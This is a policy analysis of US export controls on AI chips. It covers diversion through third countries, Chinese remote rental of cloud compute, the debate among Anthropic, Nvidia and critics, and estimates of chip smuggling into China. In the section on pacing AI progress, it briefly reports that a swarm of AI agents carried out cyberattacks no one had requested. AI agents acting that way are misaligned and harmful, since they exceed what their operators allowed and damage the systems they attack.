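# Restricting AI chip exports to swing states and blocking adversaries from renting computing power abroad

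## How AI chips are controlled, and why renting them was not covered

US export controls on AI chips restrict who outside the country can obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. They mainly target China but also cover Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Since the controls began in October 2022, policymakers have debated two ways of extending them. One is to limit chip exports to third countries, those that are neither the United States nor a target of its controls, because a chip sent there can end up with a barred buyer (diversion). The other is to stop Chinese and Russian customers from using chips located in countries such as Malaysia over the internet (remote access). Supporters expect both measures to slow a rival's AI development. In November 2026 the US government adopted a version of each.

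### Chips, clusters and rental

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that AI chips are suited to training and running AI models because they do a very large number of simple calculations at once. The computing power they supply is called compute. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, using figures from Stanford's AI Index, reports that US firms' chips supplied 96 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, with Nvidia's alone supplying 67 percent.

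Training means running data through a model and repeatedly correcting its internal numbers, called weights. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the model across many chips, and they split the data across many copies of the model. The chips have to exchange results after each step before starting the next, and slow links leave expensive processors idle. Developers therefore use clusters of thousands of chips in one place, joined by very fast connections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about eight weeks on its 2,048 linked chips, or some 318 years on a single chip. Running a finished model (inference) is less demanding because separate copies can work on small groups of chips in different buildings.

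A developer can buy a cluster or rent one. In a rental, one company may own the building and supply the power and cooling, while a cloud provider owns and maintains the servers inside. Sometimes a single firm does both. The customer logs in to a share of the machines, uploads code and data, and downloads the results, which in a training job include the finished model. The chips stay in the data center throughout. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that providers already meter usage for billing and can cut a customer off in real time, which nobody can do with a chip that has been sold. But providers generally say that they do not look at what customers run, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Tan also reports that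 Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. A lease that long covers most of a chip's useful life, so for training it is close to ownership.

### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. A seller needs a BIS licence when the chip's destination, buyer or intended use requires one. BIS judges each application under a stated policy. "Case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open, while "presumption of denial" means the seller should expect a refusal. The licence requirement also applies after the first sale, to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country when the chip's user or use changes.

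Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It includes China (with Hong Kong) and Russia, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The Entity List names individual organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A company can be added to it without having broken any rule. BIS (2025) warned that this could happen to foreign firms that train AI models for D:5 parties if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

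The licence requirement also covers purchases that Chinese companies make abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since 17 November 2023, the seller has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer itself is located. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore requires a licence.

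Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but American law can still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or factory equipment. The version for AI chips, set out in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, applies only to items that meet both a "product scope" and a "destination scope". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), notes that BIS kept the worldwide destination scope when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil can therefore fall under US rules.

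### Measuring a chip

The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the operation's bit length (the number of binary digits in each value). AI chips can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so TPP is about the same for both. TPP is based on "dense" arithmetic, whereas Nvidia often advertises rates twice as high by assuming the chip can skip values that are zero.

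Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, has a published dense rate of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a rate of about 2,250 trillion, and 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. Both results are far above 4,800, the main licensing threshold for data-centre chips.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100. Analysts use the unit to add up the computing power of fleets with different chips. A simple way to convert a chip to H100e is to divide its TPP by the H100's.

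| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 |

The H100e unit ignores memory. An H200 counts as one H100 although it reads its memory over 40 percent faster, which matters a good deal for inference, or running finished models. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the US limits, rates low in H100e but is much more capable at inference.

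H100e also helps in judging claims about scale. Tan considers the roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used in an Indonesian data centre enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adapt an existing one) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. If the chips were B200s, they amount to about 5,200 H100e. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same TPP and slower links, so INF Tech's cluster would have had about two and a half times that computing power. Tan's judgement is fair for the largest American training runs, but too dismissive if the concern is a capable model somewhat behind them.

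### What China may buy

The controls date from 7 October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them, making it unlawful to sell the H800 to China without a licence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. The US eased controls on the H200 in January 2026, and in November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip rental.

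Before the easing, the H20 marked the upper limit of what Chinese firms could lawfully buy from Nvidia, by Tang and Tran's account. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved more powerful chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 passes on both counts and the B200 fails on both. There are further conditions:

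- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of units shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, though it may do so by sampling.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

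The easing applies only to chips exported from the United States for use in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries. A Beijing firm might therefore get a licence to install H200s in China but would probably be refused one for its own data centre in Malaysia, which gives it another reason to rent chips there.

BIS has not repealed the January rule, but Nvidia has stopped selling under it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, telling investors on 17 November that shipments had ended and that the sales forecast included none. Kress gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Part of the obstacle is that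 China has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology; about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. As of early December 2026, a Chinese company may still lawfully buy an H200 with a licence but has little prospect of a new delivery.

### Why rental fell outside the rules

Export control law developed around things that cross borders. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether selling computing capacity over the internet fell under the export rules. BIS (2009) answered the following January that it did not, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and was not the exporter if the customer sent the results of the computation abroad. BIS made an exception for providers who knew that their service would directly assist work on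 missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. BIS restated the 2009 position and its reasoning in a later opinion about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

None of this was odd at the time. The 2009 letter concerns data storage and "pre-determined programs", and no one was then renting clusters to train language models. The letter's answer stayed in place as the uses of rented computing changed.

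Suppose a Beijing company wants 5,000 B200s in Malaysia. If its Malaysian subsidiary orders them, the seller needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. Before November 2026, however, the seller generally needed no licence if a Malaysian cloud provider ordered the same chips, installed them in the same building and leased them all to the Beijing company for five years. The main exception came from the May 2025 statement, in which BIS said a licence may be necessary if a party knows that a model trained for a D:5 customer will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The typical Chinese client was developing an ordinary commercial chatbot, so the provider had no such knowledge.

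The legality of the earlier rentals is now in dispute. In May 2026 Tan called them perfectly legal. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments as significant but contestable. BIS (2026) presents the new restrictions as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

### Renting abroad and renting in the United States

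A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre in a third country or in the United States, and the law treats the two differently. Shipping chips to Malaysia, for example, is an export, so BIS can attach conditions, including limits on who may use the chips later. Tan notes that BIS had this power for years and did not use it. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought such conditions were "quite doable".

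Chips that an American company installs in Virginia are never exported, so BIS has no shipment to license, and Tan finds that its tools for restricting foreign users of those chips are limited. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export control authority to remote access, wherever the chips are.

According to Tan, there is solid evidence that Chinese firms rent computing power in third countries, but little is known about rentals inside the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to avoid American intelligence collection, which is legally and practically easier inside the United States. If they can no longer rent abroad but can still rent in the United States, some may do so despite the risk of surveillance.

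### Swing states

Renting chips in third countries also depends on the governments that host the data centres. In this debate, a swing state is a third country with ties to both Washington and Beijing that has not yet settled on a technology supplier. Common examples are the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The term comes from American elections, where it means a state that either party could win. Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine popularised it in foreign policy with a 2012 report, *Global Swing States*, about Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey.

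The term "swing state" has no legal force and does not match the categories in the rules. In November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, not because of their political alignment. The list includes Singapore, a close security partner of the United States. The two Gulf states are absent because exports to them already require a licence under an older country group.

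## The argument for restriction, step by step

The case for restricting chips in third countries grew out of the case for keeping them from China at all. In autumn 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced compute with national security. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account of the policy, Washington wanted both to help American companies build the most advanced AI and to slow China's progress. Whether chips in Malaysia or the Emirates matter to that effort depends on a chain of claims:

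1. Compute limits AI progress.
2. The United States and its allies control the best supply of compute.
3. Chips in third countries reach the rival, through diversion or rental.
4. For training AI models, renting chips is close to owning them.
5. Controls must therefore follow the user of a chip as well as its shipment.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, defends most of these steps in its policy paper *2028* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the most prominent critic of the conclusion. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

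### Compute as a limit on progress

The evidence begins with scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and training compute. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the Commerce Department, adds that the training compute of notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. A developer that cannot keep adding chips should therefore fall behind. The submission also cites Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said that the embargo on high-end chips was the main constraint and that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results. Less efficient use of data could raise that to four times.

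Anthropic also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI. American labs have increased their training compute about fivefold each year, while Chinese labs have managed about threefold since late 2021. At those rates, compute grows about 125-fold in three years for American labs and 27-fold for Chinese labs. Anthropic treats the Chinese slowdown as an apparent effect of export controls. But the slowdown began in late 2021, before the controls were introduced in October 2022, so the controls cannot have started it.

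More awkwardly for the argument, Chinese models are still close behind. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more, which is not much for such a large gap in compute. It says Chinese labs get chips by smuggling and through foreign data centres, and also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that distillation helps these labs make up for their lack of compute. This defends the claim but also weakens it, because if copying can replace some compute, then taking compute away slows a lab by less. Anthropic replies that distillation also needs a good deal of compute.

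Efficiency raises a similar problem. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), points to DeepSeek's cheap and capable model as a sign that China can do without the best chips. Anthropic responds that better algorithms multiply the value of compute, and that finding them takes experiments, which also use compute. That seems right, because once a technique is public, a lab with ten times the chips can use it too. But nobody can work out from this how many months of lead a given number of chips provides.

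*Securing the AGI Laurel*, written by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the test is whether one Chinese lab can gather enough AI chips to match an American one, not how many chips each country has. Harithas projected that the United States would have about three times as many as China at the end of 2025. But the largest American training runs then used about 100,000 chips, and he thought China could match that and perhaps the next few increases in scale. He expected a single model to need millions of chips by 2030, at which point China's mixture of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips would no longer be enough. On this view, compute limits China more in the long run than it does now. His count left out smuggled chips and foreign clouds, the channels in dispute here.

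### Who controls the supply

Few people dispute that the best AI chips come from the United States and its allies. Nvidia and AMD design them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan using Dutch machines from ASML, and Samsung and Micron are among the memory suppliers. The United States therefore needs other governments' cooperation to control the supply. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Konstantin Pilz, founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, on why Chinese companies still want American chips: "It's still the best thing they can get their hands on."

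The disagreement is about how long this will last. ITIF reported in 2025 that analysts expected the newest Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, to match the H100's performance at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output for 2026 is 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Both could be true, because a company can make a good chip in small numbers. Quantity matters more here, since a country that cannot make enough chips will keep looking for them abroad. The five-to-seven-year leases that Chinese companies sign in Southeast Asia suggest that they cannot get what they need at home.

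### How chips in third countries reach China

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was the witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened the hearing by saying that companies were using smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to get round the rules. He cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

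Huang conceded part of this, telling Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Both statements can be true because Nvidia often does not know who ends up using its chips. Huang called it "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know users several layers down the supply chain, according to IANS's wire report from the hearing, *Huang tells Senate there is 'largely no difference'* (2026).

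Nvidia has built a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang said can verify the identity and location of chips held by its customers' customers. Some customers will not accept it. Even if they all did, checking a chip's location would help against diversion but not against rental, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be.

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, pointed out that Nvidia's revenue in Singapore had grown from $2 billion to $23 billion in two years, and said that "a good bit of that was remote access". Sales figures cannot show how much was remote access, but Nvidia and its critics now agree that some chips in third countries serve Chinese users.

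Stopping diversion requires better enforcement of existing law, while stopping rental required a new rule. Sending fewer chips to third countries would reduce both, but it would also hurt every other customer there.

### Renting and owning

Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang whether a Chinese company remotely using Nvidia chips located in Singapore could develop meaningfully different AI capabilities from one that physically had the chips. "There's largely no difference," he replied, as IANS reports. He added that remote access was "not a loophole of the last policy" but "a feature" of it, and that the policy "had wisdom in it". When Britt asked about the downside of changing the policy, Huang answered "decoupling", the separation of the American and Chinese technology industries.

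Huang accepts that renting is close to owning and infers that Washington meant to allow it. He is partly right, since BIS kept its 2009 position on rental and for years did not use its power over exported chips. Tan suggests that officials may have wanted to see what Chinese companies were doing, preserve American firms' market share, and keep something to threaten later. But leaving an old policy in place is weak evidence that it was wise. Huang's own answer also makes the policy harder to defend, because if remote use and possession give a company the same capabilities, a government that forbids only one needs a reason unrelated to capabilities.

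Weapons in the field are an exception. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips. A drone cannot depend on a connection to a data centre in Malaysia. Rented chips can still contribute to such weapons, because a developer can train a model on them, download it and run it on a much smaller number of its own chips. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. A developer could train models for this purpose on rented chips.

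Renting and owning are less alike for Washington. Providers can cut off a tenant, and renting may also let American agencies learn more about what the tenant is doing. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Such surveillance is probably the best reason to treat rental more leniently than sale, but it applies mainly to American providers and is a poor defence of rentals from a small Indonesian or Malaysian company.

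### From the shipment to the user

According to Tan, the core rationale for cloud controls is that it makes little sense to restrict chip sales while letting the same customers rent the chips' computing power. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export control system.

Consistency alone does not favour restriction, because Washington could also be consistent by selling China the chips. It moved partway towards that in January 2026, when it eased controls on the H200. The argument for closing the rental route instead depends on the earlier claims about compute and supply.

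Restricting access also requires identifying users. Tan notes that a developer can hide by splitting a training job among data centres so that no provider sees its full size, renting through a shell company, or disguising its location with a virtual private network. Since Nvidia says it cannot trace users, cloud providers have to do most of the identification through know-your-customer checks. Tan also argues for covering foreign and American data centres together, but the November rule leaves out the American ones. Huang defended the old policy but told the committee that the new one was "a step in the right direction" and that more would be needed.

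### Limiting the swing states themselves

The risk of model theft is one argument for limiting chip exports to swing states that would hold even if no Chinese company rented computing power there. To run a model in a foreign data centre, a company has to put a copy of the weights there, and anyone who steals the weights has the finished model without paying for the chips or the training. The risk depends heavily on the building's security and on the host government's power over the operator. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 reflected this worry. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models as well as chips.

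Anthropic backed that rule and also made an industrial argument for keeping data centres in the United States. The American share of world chip production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Chinese firms now control more than 90 percent of the solar panel industry, which began in the United States. Anthropic warned that the country could lose AI infrastructure in the same way without strong export controls. The comparison is loose, because a Gulf data centre that runs on Nvidia chips still depends on an American supplier, unlike a Chinese solar factory.

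The security argument is better, but it partly conflicts with Anthropic's later advice that Washington should promote exports of American AI hardware and models. The company's answer is that the exported infrastructure should be "trusted", but that leaves open which countries qualify.

Restriction also gives Washington bargaining power. A government that needs American licences for its data centres has reason to accept American conditions, and some swing states have made such deals. Tan describes similar bargaining with Beijing, in which the Trump administration suspended newly expanded export controls partly in return for continued access to Chinese rare earths. Closing the rental route would make a chip licence more valuable, since the buyer would have fewer alternatives. But Washington can only bargain with a restriction it is willing to lift, so this argument supports licensing rather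 than a permanent ban.

China also has bargaining power. After Washington extended controls to Chinese majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths. According to Tan, China accounts for 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing.

Limits could also lead swing states to buy from Chinese suppliers. ITIF made this objection to the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that 120 countries could receive. But Tan observes that Chinese companies are currently so short of AI chips that they have few to export, so the objection is stronger for the 2030s than for this year.

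### Slowing China so that the United States can slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a different reason for wanting controls. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down for safety. Export controls were his best guess at a solution, though he allowed that the effort might be futile. He reasoned that if controls gave the United States a two-year lead, it could use perhaps six months of it to make its models safe and still be ahead.

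The argument became more pressing in 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI was speeding up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the international part of the plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still rejected a pause. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from a research firm that follows China, draws the implication that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down as well.

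Amodei wants controls first because a six-month slowdown would leave 18 months of a two-year lead but use up all of a six-month one. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with the several months it estimated in May 2026.

Anthropic's own account of Chinese progress complicates this argument. If Chinese labs keep up partly by copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy and slow them down too. The United States could then slow down somewhat and still keep its lead, even without new controls. How much it could slow down depends on how far Chinese progress relies on this copying, known as distillation.

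Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

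Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, raises a problem for any plan that combines controls with cooperation. He argues that China will not sign a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Anthropic believes that talks on safety go best when the American lead is large. Both want controls to be available, but they differ on what the controls are for. If the aim is a mutual deal, Washington has to be ready to give up some of the controls, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them in place.

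### A toy model of the rival's response

So far the argument has left out how the rival responds. Let D be the rival's domestic compute and T the compute it uses in third countries, for a total of D + T. Restriction removes some amount R of T (all of it, if enforcement is perfect). It also gives the rival a reason to build more chips at home, which adds some amount G to D. The rival's new total is D + T − R + G, which is smaller than before only if G is less than R.

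Suppose D is 100, T is 40 and restriction removes 30:

| | No restriction | Restriction, G = 10 | Restriction, G = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic compute | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Third-country compute | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 120 | 160 |

Restriction cuts the rival's compute by a seventh if the domestic response is weak, but it backfires if the response is strong, because the rival's compute then rises by a seventh.

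Only growth that restriction causes belongs in G. If China would have built a factory anyway, its output is part of D. Much of the dispute over self-reliance is about how much growth belongs in each term, which is hard to settle because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

Timing also matters, because a provider can end a lease in weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. If G were 5 in the first year, 20 in the second and 45 in the third, the rival would be 25 short, then 10 short, then 15 ahead, so restriction would have held it back for two years.

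But T would also have grown. Rogelberg reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the overseas data-centre leasing of China's largest cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029. If T rose to 80 and restriction still removed three quarters of it, R would be 60, and a G of 45 would no longer be enough to catch up. Evasion, however, would make R smaller. Pilz expects smuggling networks to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as Southeast Asia becomes harder to operate in.

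The totals can also mislead, for the reason Harithas gives. Suppose the 100 units of domestic compute are split evenly among ten companies, the 40 units abroad form a single cluster, and training a frontier model takes 30 units in one place. Cutting that cluster to 10 units removes the only place where the rival could train the model, even if scattered domestic growth raises the rival's total to 160. If instead one company can assemble 30 units at home, the rival can still train the model under the same restriction and loses only some experiments and some capacity to serve customers.

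Finally, other customers will rent or buy most of the chips that Chinese companies cannot, and some of those customers will be American. The American lead in compute could therefore grow even when G equals R.

### Objections of principle

One objection is that Washington can cut off rented compute only once. Tan argues that the United States could impose a cutoff quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, and that doing so early would give up future leverage for marginal gains. A cutoff would do the most damage when Chinese labs relied heavily on rented chips and had no time to replace them.

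Supporters of restriction reply that the threat of a cutoff loses value the longer it is held in reserve. Beijing is already requiring its technology companies to use more Chinese chips, and a later cutoff cannot take back the models they train in the meantime. Who is right depends largely on how fast AI improves itself. Rhodium Group describes the underlying dispute as whether full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. A delayed cutoff may come too late if a decisive lead is close, but waiting does much less harm if the effects are gradual.

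BIS has since used much of this lever in the November rule. Saying it could be used "only once" was a slight exaggeration, since an agency can relax a rule and tighten it again, though it cannot repeat the surprise.

Huang and Nvidia argue the opposite, that dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software find it hard to switch away, which lets Washington threaten them. Restriction, they argue, gives up that leverage.

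The objection does not fit well with another of Huang's positions. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*, he has consistently argued that limits on sales to China hurt American competitiveness without slowing Chinese AI. If Chinese AI does just as well without American chips, China does not depend on them in a way Washington could exploit. Both claims can be true only if China depends on the chips for cost and convenience, which gives Washington little leverage in a serious dispute. A threat to cut off supply is also useful only if the government might carry it out. Dependence is a better argument for renting out computing power than for selling chips, because a provider can end a rental.

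The self-reliance objection is that G will be large. ITIF argues that shutting American firms out of China gives Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace them and a bigger market to sell to. It cites Huawei, which moved production of its Ascend chips from Taiwan to mainland China after American restrictions and had an improved version within about two years.

Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the export controls. ITIF's own figures partly support this. The Chinese government set up semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before the controls began in October 2022, and another of 344 billion in 2024. The controls may have contributed to the increase in 2024, but they clearly did not start the policy of funding chips.

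Anthropic also doubts that a lack of money is holding Chinese chipmakers back. They lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, and they cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory. If that is right, G stays small however strong the incentive, at least until China can build the machines itself. ITIF would rather control this equipment than the chips, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It proposes equipment controls as an alternative to broad chip controls, but in the toy model the two work together, because the harder it is for China to get the machines, the less domestic growth a restriction on chips can provoke.

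## Estimates of how much computing power reaches China through third countries

The toy model used invented numbers, and nobody publishes the real ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, reports that none of the four major American cloud providers would disclose what share of their compute serves companies based in China. The US government may not know much more. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rent chips overseas.

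Outside researchers have therefore had to estimate how many restricted chips smugglers have brought into China and how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is a crime under US law, so researchers can find evidence of it in indictments and odd customs records. Rental was mostly legal until November 2026, so nobody prosecuted it, and researchers look for it in press releases, tender documents and earnings calls.

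### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), puts the compute smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper calculates the total twice, once from cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from the market for banned chips inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

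The supply-chain calculation starts from twelve cases that prosecutors or journalists have made public. They involve about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e), and two of them account for nearly 90% of the H100e total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion (about 141,000 H100e). In the other, about 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) appeared to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

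Epoch AI adjusts these figures in its model. Prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, so the model counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it counts between none and all of the missing chips. It then subtracts about a fifth for mistaken reports. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that is detected, with a middle value of 25 percent.

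A rough calculation suggests that the detection rate alone can produce nearly all of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. Using midpoints for the two big cases reduces 282,000 to about 190,000, and removing a fifth leaves 153,000. If that is the detected quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000, compared with a median of 530,000 in the full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input. A detection rate of 80 percent would instead give a total of 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million. Epoch AI's range for this calculation is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

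Nobody has measured the share of chip smuggling that is detected, so the researchers chose a rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where about 25 percent of cases come to light, and corporate fraud, where 33 percent do. They expect chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals. This is reasonable, but the rate is still a guess based partly on other crimes.

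Epoch AI's market calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

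The published estimate of 660,000 comes from averaging random draws from the two calculations. Averaging narrows the range, because a very high draw from one is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. The narrower range is justified if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated. But misjudging how visible this trade is would skew both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

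The seller-counting method goes back to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk kept that figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, which it counts as about 2.5 H100e each (slightly more than the 2.3 for a B200 based on TPP).

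The three estimates share a model and much of the same reporting, so their agreement does little to confirm them. They also change considerably with each new case. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public.

The 660,000 H100e smuggled into China is about 3 percent of the global stock but about a third of the compute inside China, which is the share that matters for export controls. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is roughly right as a share of world supply.

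### Customs and procurement records

Official records offer a check on these models. C4ADS, a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for the New York Times and found that some buyers of restricted chips were on the US Entity List. Its later report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials. Trade data also showed 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

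At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would hold around 440 chips. The report therefore documents roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of the number Epoch AI estimates. This small total does not contradict the larger estimates, because Kondi counted only chips named in the records, and smugglers have a strong reason not to name them. The report identifies some of the buyers and routes but is not much help in estimating quantity.

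Customs totals cover far more trade but are harder to interpret. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the hardware cost in Epoch AI's two largest cases, $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 200,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of AI chips.

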